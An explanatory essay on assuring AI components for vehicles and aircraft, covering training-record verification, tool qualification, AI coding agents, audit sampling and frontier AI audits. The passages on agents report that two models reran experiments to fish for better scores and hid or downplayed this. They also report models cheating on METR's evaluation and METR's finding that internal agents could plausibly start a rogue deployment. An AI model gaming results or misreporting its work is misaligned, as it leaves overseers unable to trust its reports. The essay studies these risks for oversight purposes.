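None of these methods proves that the recorded data and settings produced the model. Training again from the same records and comparing the hashes usually fails to confirm it, because computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and the small differences grow over thousands of training steps.

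*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) assumes that no two training runs end with exactly the same weights. Developers can often get identical results by running operations in a fixed order on an identical machine, but this slows training somewhat, and an auditor seldom has an identical machine.

EASA asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible. It connects this with keeping variance low, so it seems to want retrained models to perform alike, but not necessarily to have identical weights. Suppose five models trained from the same record detect between 95.8% and 96.3% of stop signs. This is good evidence that the recorded process produces models of that quality. But perhaps only two of the five would misread the half-hidden sign. Retraining can't reliably recreate a particular error, so the supplier has to keep the original weights.

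*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposes a finer check. The developer saves the weights at regular checkpoints, along with the batches of data used between them. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and measures how far the new weights are from the saved ones. It allows a small distance for the rounding differences. The method was originally meant to let developers prove they had done the computing needed to train a model, which a thief with a copy of the finished model would struggle to do. The case for it relied on experiments suggesting that forging a record would take as much computing as honest training.

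Later work has weakened that case considerably. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents forgeries that work under different settings of the check and take a fraction of the computation that earlier ones needed. It concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version of the check without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

Forged records of the training data should worry a safety assessor most. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a forged record can use a different sequence of data batches and still end at the same final model. If one record includes an image, another omits it and both pass the check, the verifier can't tell whether the model was trained on that image. A supplier that had trained on its test images could in principle use such a record to hide this.

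*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* responds by combining several checks, such as looking for odd jumps in the model's errors or weights between checkpoints. It reports that together they deal with all the forgeries published by then. Repeating the training takes so much computation that a verifier can repeat only a few segments. If a developer had forged 10 of 1,000 segments, repeating 20 at random would include a forged one only about 18% of the time. The checks that need less computation can cover every segment, but they could still miss new kinds of forgery. A proof that passes all these checks would make it more credible that the recorded training produced the model, though the labels could still be wrong.

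### Missing and late entries

Proof-of-learning can't reveal an experiment that nobody logged. Suppose an engineer trains 200 candidates for Hawkins's component and logs only the 12 that look promising. An assessor will think the chosen model was the best of 12, when it was the best of 200, and will underestimate how much of its score is due to luck. The discarded runs may also have contained useful warnings, such as that every model trained without the truck's weights did badly in fog.

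The best remedy is for the training system to number and log every run automatically, including the ones that crash, so that a deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbers. The company doesn't need to store the weights of all 200 models, only their settings, dataset hashes and scores, which take up very little space. An engineer can still avoid the system by training a model on a personal computer.

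Automatic logs don't record people's reasons, and engineers may be tempted to write these down only after seeing the results. By then, the choice of model 3b can look inevitable. A team that decides how to weigh missed signs against false detections only after seeing the scores can pick whichever balance favours the model it already prefers. EASA warns of similar after-the-fact justification when developers check whether their data are representative, and tells them to first set requirements for choosing the checking method.

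A timestamp from an outside service can prove that the team's selection criteria existed on 2 March, a week before the test results arrived, but not that the team used them. A late entry can still be useful if it shows the date on which it was written. For example, an engineer who reconstructs a lost labelling instruction from old emails gives the assessor something to check.

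## Tools and AI agents that do the development work

Developers use dozens of programs to make a learned component, and AI models now do some of the work that people used to do with those programs. An error in any of this software can cause a fault in the product. For example, the development record may list the program that cropped a camera's training images, but an assessor still has to find out whether it cropped them correctly.

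### Why a tool needs its own evidence

A tool can introduce an error, as when a program that converts the camera's model to run on its chip rounds some weights wrongly. A tool can also miss an existing error. If the program that scores the camera's tests has a bug and marks every answer on a "no entry" sign as correct, the model itself is unchanged, but the team may release a version it would otherwise have rejected.

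Testing the component can reveal the conversion error, because the converted model will misread signs that the original read correctly. Testing can't reveal the bug in the scoring program, because that program produces the test results. The bug will also affect every "no entry" sign in every release. The company therefore needs either a separate check on the tool's output or tool qualification, which means showing that developers can rely on the tool for a particular task.

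### How ISO 26262 grades a tool

ISO sets out its method for grading tools in clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8. The team first describes how it will use the tool, including the version, the settings, the task and the highest ASIL of anything the tool helps to make. The grade applies only to that use, so the same program can need qualification for one job and not for another.

The team then rates the tool's impact. The rating is TI1 if the team can argue that the tool, even if it malfunctioned, could not introduce or fail to detect an error in a safety-related part. Otherwise it is TI2. A program for typing up meeting notes gets TI1, while most programs that handle data, training or tests get TI2.

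For error detection, the team judges how likely it is to prevent a wrong output or notice it afterwards. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else, including cases where nobody knows. Later steps in development count too, so an unreliable tool can get TD1 if somebody checks its output thoroughly. The two grades together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

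| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name is confusing, because TCL3 is the level at which the company needs the most extra evidence. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. For the other levels ISO permits four methods. It recommends all of them at every ASIL, and highly recommends them as follows:

| Method | For TCL2 | For TCL3 |
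|---|---|---|
| Confidence from earlier use | ASIL A to C | ASIL A and B |
| Evaluation of how the tool's maker developed it | ASIL A to C | ASIL A and B |
| Validation of the tool | ASIL D | ASIL C and D |
| Development of the tool under a safety standard | ASIL D | ASIL C and D |

Earlier use of a tool counts as evidence only if it was similar and the company has records of what went wrong. For validation, the team runs the tool on cases with known answers and studies any malfunctions. ISO doesn't define "high" or "medium" confidence numerically, so two careful teams could grade the same tool differently. Most of the argument is about detection because it determines whether the team has to qualify the tool.

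### A labelling tool

Suppose the camera has to meet ASIL B, and the supplier uses an AI model to draft boxes around signs before labellers correct the boxes. Training on a wrong box can make the camera detect signs incorrectly, so the AI model's tool impact is TI2.

The detection grade depends on what the labellers do. If two people also label every image without seeing the draft, and software flags each disagreement, TD1 is reasonable and the tool needs no qualification, but the tool saves hardly any work. If one labeller looks at each draft and clicks "accept", the supplier saves far more work, but people get used to accepting suggestions that are usually right.

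Checking a sample gives less protection than it may seem to. Suppose that in a dataset of 52,000 images, the tool draws boxes around only the visible half of 90 partly hidden stop signs, each in a different image. A random sample of 1,000 images has about an 83% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer must then notice the mistake, and somebody must look for the rest. TD2 therefore seems fair, which makes the tool TCL2.

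At ASIL B, ISO's preferred methods for TCL2 are earlier use and an evaluation of how the maker developed the tool. For this tool, I expect validation to be more useful, for example by testing it on 500 half-hidden signs whose correct boxes people have already agreed on.

The grade should fall to TD3 if the same tool also drafts the labels for the test images, because the camera can then learn the tool's mistake and be marked correct for repeating it.

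### A training framework

A training framework is the software library that calculates how to adjust a model's weights. Its impact is also TI2. Choosing TD1 for it would be too optimistic. A team may justify that choice by claiming that testing the camera will reveal the framework's faults, since many of them would make the camera read signs badly. But a fault that appears only when training runs on several processors might make the camera slightly worse at night, and the team would probably blame the images.

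Popular frameworks have many users who report faults publicly, which is a good start for an argument from earlier use. But new versions come out often, and experience with an older version on different processors is weaker evidence.

The supplier can start validating the framework with calculations whose answers are known. During training, the framework calculates gradients, which measure how quickly the error changes as a weight changes. If the error is w² and the weight is 3, the gradient should be 6. A test can check the framework's result by moving the weight slightly in each direction and dividing the change in error by the change in weight: (3.001² − 2.999²) / 0.002 = 6. The supplier can run thousands of these tests on the operations its network uses. They won't show that a week of training on 64 processors went correctly, so the supplier should also train a small network whose results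 it already knows.

### What the newer documents add

Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in AI development frameworks separately from confidence in other tools that support the AI safety life cycle, and adds principles for training and evaluating models from data. The separation is sensible because a person can spot a labelling tool's mistake, such as a misplaced box around a sign, by looking at it, but can't find errors that way in the million weights a framework might produce.

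ISO/PAS 8800 mainly concerns AI inside the vehicle, which ISO matches to usage levels A1, A2 and C in ISO/IEC TR 5469. TR 5469 also covers the use of AI to design and develop safety functions. AI that a team uses only during development is at level B1 if the resulting function can make automated decisions, and at level B2 if it can't. For example, an AI model that writes code for automatic braking would be at B1. Since TR 5469 imposes no requirements, a carmaker would probably have to follow the tool rules in ISO 26262 instead.

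In a September 2026 paper, EASA said that AI tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. If a safety-related activity relies on output that hasn't been verified this way, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. The principle is old in aviation, where DO-178C already ties tool qualification to whether anyone verifies the output. Much depends on what counts as full and independent verification. Checking a 2% sample of the output isn't full verification, and a second copy of the same AI model is hardly independent of the first.

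### AI agents as developers

An AI agent is a model that uses software, such as a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps with little instruction along the way. It can write a program, run an experiment and report the results.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The figure is for August, up from under 1% in February. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield explain in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that "leads" means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. They point out that the human doesn't have to understand the work.

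According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each was. That model found no fully autonomous tasks. People need to check Claude's estimate of its own share of the work, though the rise since February is too large to be mostly a grading error.

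LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 90% of Anthropic's code, according to the company's October stock-market filing. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports that, according to the amended filing, the share was above 90% in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

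Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Such percentages don't show how much people contributed, because an AI model can write every line of a change that a human planned and checked closely. An assessor who hears a similar figure from a supplier should ask what work people did on the code.

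### How reliable their work is

One recent field study is fairly reassuring about code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

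Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Individual developers' adoption and use of AI accounted for about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, so it may or may not be due to AI. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, but developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before. This is good evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but weaker evidence about safety, because a dangerous mistake can stay in a program for years before anyone has a reason to undo it.

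Agents' reports on experiments are less trustworthy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique, using 3,000 hours of GPU time each. Epoch AI then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 did not improve on the baseline.

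Both agents reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. The test covered only two models and one invention, and inventing a technique is harder than most of what a camera supplier would ask an agent to do. But an agent working for a supplier could also leave failed runs out of its report. An automatic log of training runs helps only if the agent can't edit it.

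#### Teams of agents

Companies also run agents in teams, where a check can be missed because no agent takes it on. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The researchers told the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

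No agent could meet both the safety and cost requirements. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Each treatment cost $4,000 and each discharge $500, so even treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

The share of sepsis cases caught was lower for teams of agents than for single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 points with two others, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across all the models, the gap was 24 points, but it fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these differences.

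Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. These changes did more, on average:

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| One coder made responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to edit any file | 26 points |
| A safety document from the project manager | 15 points |
| Both | 32 points |

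On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was only 3 to 17 points. A safety lead alone helped some models but not others, and the combination was again the most reliable. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to read the transcripts. Their score also rewards caution, so a program that treated every patient would get full marks. An assessor can still use the result on neglected checks to ask which agent, if any, had the job of testing the finished system.

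### Tool, worker or neither

Safety standards have rules for tools and rules for people, and an agent fits neither very well.

The case for treating it as a tool is that a company runs it like any other program and remains responsible for what it produces. Under ISO's method, an agent that writes the camera's software has an impact of TI2. If people check every change thoroughly, the agent is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. If they don't, it is probably at TCL3, and all four qualification methods run into trouble:

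- **Earlier use** counts for little when the AI company replaces the model every few months and each task is different.
- **The maker's development process** is mostly hidden from a car supplier.
- **Validation** needs a defined set of tasks, whereas an agent may do almost anything and may write different code each time it gets the same instruction.
- **A safety standard** for developing general-purpose models doesn't exist yet.

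Treating an agent as a tool means checking all of its output, unless its job is very narrow. For example, an agent that only renames image files would be easy to qualify, or to check with a ten-line program.

An AI agent can also be treated as a worker rather than a tool. Employers can't validate an engineer on every possible task either, so they rely on past work and on supervision, which they relax as the person proves reliable. Epoch AI tried something similar in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which graded agents on the group's own office tasks by the standards Epoch sets for its staff. The best models averaged 65%. Treating an agent as a worker would allow lighter human review of the kinds of work it has done well before.

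But a competence record is much less useful for an agent than for a person. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can handle, measured by the time a human expert would need. The estimate ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR counted the cases in which the model cheated. That range is too wide for an employer to decide what to delegate. The record also goes out of date with each new model version, and nine agents on one model can share a blind spot, which nine engineers seldom do. Even I1, the lowest grade of independence that requires a separate checker, assumes that the checker is a different person.

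Bodkin and colleagues suggest assessing whether the humans responsible understand what the agent did, an approach that fits neither category. In their proposed comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of work and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people who directed and accepted it. Those people may use AI to find and display the work, but not to answer. At least one of them must be able to explain the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its main decisions. If nobody can, the company must stop any release that depends on the work until the problem is fixed.

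Bodkin and colleagues designed this for companies that build frontier AI models, and it is still a proposal. It requires reviewers to do more than click "approve". But people who understand a program can still miss its mistakes, as the reactor's programmers did.

I think the rules for tools are the best place to start, because they depend on whether someone would catch a mistake, which matters regardless of who or what made it. The rules for people are more useful for organising the work, for example by giving one agent responsibility for testing the whole system. A human still has to answer for the result, and a comprehension audit is a reasonable way to check whether they can.

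### When output outgrows review

All these approaches need reviewers' time, which is running short. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
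| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that got a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to 245.

Most of the reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported more pull requests because of AI. Human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and that people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. This may be a sensible way to look for sabotage, but it would fall far short of the full verification that EASA describes.

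For a safety component, a shortage of reviewers changes the coding agent's grade. Suppose the camera supplier rates its agent TCL1 because an engineer checks every change. The engineer can properly check ten changes a day, but the agent starts producing 30. If the supplier releases all 30, it can no longer justify TD1 and needs to qualify the agent, which it probably can't do. An assessor can catch this by comparing the number of changes with the hours reviewers had.

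The supplier could add automated review, but an AI reviewer is also a tool that can miss errors, so it needs its own evidence. It is easier to justify a conventional check, such as a program that rejects any change to the braking code that lacks a passing human-written test. The supplier could also keep agents out of the most dangerous parts of the software, so that engineers spend their time there.

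Comprehension audits need less time because auditors examine only a sample. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if the responsible people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits can therefore show that a company has broadly lost track of its agents' work, but they could easily miss the one change that makes the camera read 30 as 80. For changes that could cause such an error, the safest policy is to let the agents produce only as many as the engineers can check.

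## How auditors test whether the records are true

If a supplier says an engineer checks every change its coding agent makes, it will usually offer a log of approvals as proof. The log would look the same if the engineer clicked "approve" 30 times a day without reading anything. An auditor can use version numbers, hashes and traceability to find the right record quickly, but still has to establish whether the work it describes took place.

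Checking whether the records are true is mostly the job of the process audit. The safety assessment, which judges the component itself, draws on the audit's findings, but the two can reach different conclusions. If the traffic-sign camera's safety plan never mentioned snow, a team that carried out the plan perfectly would pass the audit, and the assessor should still reject the camera for use in Norway. A team that skipped a required review would fail the audit even if it had built a good camera. Assessors seldom have time to repeat the audit, so they depend heavily on the auditor having looked beyond the paperwork.

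### An audit in four stages

The FAA divides its reviews of aircraft software into four "stages of involvement": planning, development, verification and final. It designed them for software written by hand, but they suit a learned component fairly well. Suppose a company is developing a system that reads runway signs for pilots.

At the planning stage, the auditor reads the company's plans before the team has done much work. The plans should explain who will review the labels, how the team will keep test images out of training and what it must finish before release. The auditor might find, for example, that the plans let the person who writes the labelling rules also approve them, at a software level that requires an independent check. The company can correct this now by changing a paragraph, but a year later it might have to review thousands of labels again.

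The development review usually takes place when about half of the requirements, design and code are complete, so that the team can still change its habits. The auditor picks a requirement and follows it in both directions. Suppose the system must find a sign at 100 metres in light fog. Working forwards, the auditor finds a data requirement for 2,000 foggy images and asks to see them. The folder contains 2,000 images, but 600 are clear photographs with artificial haze added. This may be acceptable, but the team has to explain why the haze is realistic enough.

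To work backwards, the auditor starts with something in the product and looks for the requirement behind it. One line of code discards any sign less than 20 pixels tall. This rule matches no requirement, and a programmer added it to reduce false alarms. If the camera has 25 pixels per degree, a sign one metre tall appears about 14 pixels tall at 100 metres, so the code discards signs that the system has to find. The auditor might have missed this by working forwards, because every document about foggy images was in order.

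During verification, when about half of the testing is complete, the auditor picks some results and watches the team rerun those tests. The auditor also looks for failures in the test log. If a log of 400 tests has no failures, it is more likely that somebody left them out than that the team made no mistakes.

The final review comes when the software is ready for approval. The auditor checks that the file going into the aircraft is the one the team tested, that the company has dealt with earlier findings and that it has good reasons for accepting any known faults.

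### Comparing the procedure with practice

Suppose the procedure requires a second person to review every label. The auditor asks one reviewer to check the next ten labels at their own desk, which takes about 30 seconds per label. According to the log, the same reviewer approved 1,200 labels in one hour on 14 May, or one every three seconds. The reviewer may have used a button that approves a whole batch, or a colleague may have been working under the same login. Either way, the log is poor evidence that anyone looked at those labels.

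Interviews work best when the auditor questions several people separately and asks them to show what they do. As in a review of safety culture, the auditor learns more by asking about a real case, such as the last dispute with a labeller, than by asking a general question. If three reviewers describe three different ways to settle a dispute, they probably aren't following the written procedure. The manager shouldn't be in the room, because staff are unlikely to mention shortcuts such as batch approval in front of the person who asked for faster reviews.

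### How many records to check

An auditor can't examine everything, so the next problem is how much a sample proves. If a fraction *p* of the records is flawed, a record picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* random records all look sound is therefore

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5% and *n* at 59, this comes to 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if 5% or more of the records were flawed, an auditor would see 59 clean ones in a row less than one time in twenty. Auditors express this as 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are flawed. Smaller fractions need much larger samples:

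| To be 95% confident that the flawed share is below | Clean random records needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Auditors can easily read too much into a clean sample. If the company has 2,000 review records, a finding that fewer than 5% are flawed still allows for up to 99 flawed records. If only one record is flawed, a sample of 59 has about a 3% chance of including it, even if that record covers the labels for the most dangerous sign at the airport. A sensible auditor therefore takes a random sample to judge the general standard of work and separately examines the records that matter most for safety.

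If the auditor finds a flawed record, replacing it with another would defeat the purpose of sampling. The auditor needs 93 records in total to support the same claim with one flawed record in the sample.

#### When the developer controls the sample

The formula works only if the auditor picks the records at random. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 records are flawed. A random sample of 59 would contain no flawed records about twice in a million tries. If the company chooses the sample, it can avoid the flawed records by taking all 59 from the 1,600 good ones.

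A forged record can look sound, so an auditor may examine it and still miss the flaw. If a fraction *p* of the records are flawed and the auditor recognises each one only with probability *d*, the chance that a random sample of *n* records looks clean rises from (1 − *p*)ⁿ to (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. With a fifth of the records flawed and a one-in-ten chance of recognising each, a sample of 59 looks clean about 30% of the time. If the forgeries are perfect, a sample of any size looks clean.

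The auditor can draw the sample from material that nobody prepared for the audit, such as the image files in storage or the bills for computing time, since a list of completed reviews leaves out the reviews that never happened. The auditor can also ask for specific records on the spot, so that nobody has time to alter them. The most useful method is to compare each record with evidence that its author didn't control.

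### Daihatsu's safety tests

In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, the Japanese carmaker Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, admitted that it had cheated in side-impact tests. That December, an independent committee that the company had appointed reported 174 further irregularities across 25 kinds of test, the earliest from 1989. Staff had put false statements in test reports in 143 cases, improperly altered the vehicle or the test set-up in 28, and manipulated the original data in three.

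An audit of documents would have missed several of these cases. In some crash tests, staff set off the airbag with a timer because the control unit that should have triggered it wasn't ready. The crash and the measurements were real, and an auditor could have found that the report matched the raw data. But the test didn't show whether the airbag in a customer's car would go off at the right moment. In the side-impact tests that the whistleblower reported, staff had altered the lining of the front door, which made it less likely to break and leave a sharp edge. To catch either trick, somebody had to inspect the test car before the crash, or buy an ordinary car from a dealer and crash it.

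Another case was easier to detect from the records. Daihatsu had to submit results from a pole collision on each side of two hybrid models, but it used the left-side data for both sides. Two real crashes never produce identical measurements, so a search for duplicates could have exposed this.

The committee put most of the blame on management, which had set extremely tight development schedules and failed to notice the consequences. Staff felt they couldn't let a test fail because that would delay the launch. Japan's transport ministry later retested the models and gradually allowed Daihatsu to ship those that met the standards. The false reports therefore couldn't be used to tell whether a car was safe or dangerous.

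### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave it the wrong angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Congress had encouraged delegating checks to manufacturers because the FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself.

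The final report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee (September 2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the session, and none told the FAA.

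Those employees owed loyalty to both the regulator and Boeing, which paid their salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. The car standard also allows the manufacturer to employ the checker, even at its strictest grade of independence.

The records also became outdated as the aircraft's design changed. Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees each time it activated, and later raised this to as much as 2.5 degrees at low speed. An international panel of regulators found in October 2019 that Boeing hadn't updated the certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS. According to a February 2021 report by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the larger movement, but its key certification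 engineers and the people deciding how much training pilots needed said they did not.

An auditor who worked forwards from the safety analysis could have found a consistent set of documents about a 0.6-degree system. An auditor who worked backwards from the flight software would have found 2.5 degrees and traced it to an analysis of a much weaker function. This check would have required no suspicion of dishonesty, only access to the software and someone at the FAA assigned to compare it with the analysis. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over who may act on its behalf and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with those people's work.

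### Auditing a whole company

The safety analysis of MCAS described a version that Boeing no longer planned to fly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which somebody examines a part of something, or a simplified version of it, and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. The paper comes mainly from AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes independent audits of the companies building the most capable AI models. It describes four ways an auditor of such a company can be misled.

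The auditor may test the public model while a riskier one runs inside the company. The company may change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry out a harmful task as part of an agent with many tools. The company may also protect its public service but leave the model's weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

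Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a similar reason for testing earlier versions of a model as well as the final one. Some incidents, including a recent one involving the AI company Hugging Face, arose much earlier in development, when outside testers had no access.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

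| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; some internal documents; statements from the company | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
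| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus logs that reveal tampering and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company:

| Level | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
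| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Carelessness; favourable results picked from many; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
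| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditors, so an AAL-2 audit might well have missed the timer at Daihatsu. AAL-4 is for cases where neither side trusts the other, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. The lists of what each level can detect are also expert judgement, and a trial in which auditors looked for a training run that a company had hidden would test them better.

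### What real audits had reached by December 2026

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's authors were at METR, but AAL-1 is the lowest of four levels, so the rating is not especially favorable to METR. Fortune (2026) describes AAL-1 as similar to the outside evaluations that AI companies already use. The paper does not rate later audits, so their levels have to be estimated from its criteria.

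For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to stop. METR avoided some abstraction errors by assessing companies instead of one product. But the assessment covered only a month, and any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. The assessment seems closest to AAL-1, with some of the breadth of AAL-2.

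METR's access at Anthropic increased sharply that autumn. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team has six people, and Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

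The first results came three weeks after the announcement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is a good sign that METR disagreed with its client publicly. METR's access resembled AAL-2, but it used that access only to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. An AAL-2 assessment takes months and includes repeating some of the company's own tests, so this one probably falls somewhat short.

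OpenAI began a programme with four outside organisations in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December, with less access than an employee would have. OpenAI will decide on each request for more access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but notes that OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-level access in September.

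These pilots might approach AAL-2 when they finish. None of the arrangements comes near AAL-3, because no auditor has multi-year authority to examine whatever it chooses. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have told the White House they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing the audits.

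### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who relies on the audited company for income has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee is the same whatever the findings, because the auditor may lose the next contract after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose financial auditors missed enormous frauds, as a warning about relying on a few large clients.

Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. Such a limit is hard to apply to frontier AI. If one firm audited all six companies that made the promise to the White House, charged them equally and did no other work, each would supply about 17% of its fees. The firm could get below the limit by also auditing ordinary businesses, but it would need to find other work for its frontier AI specialists.

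Insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry levy could fund audits instead of the audited company. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence on how well these alternatives work. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one, but at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the company to pay. The organisations involved in this debate also have interests. The Decoder reports that AVERI's funders include an AI insurance business and employees of leading AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage explains that the institute isn't really trying to become an auditor, though it plans pilot audits.

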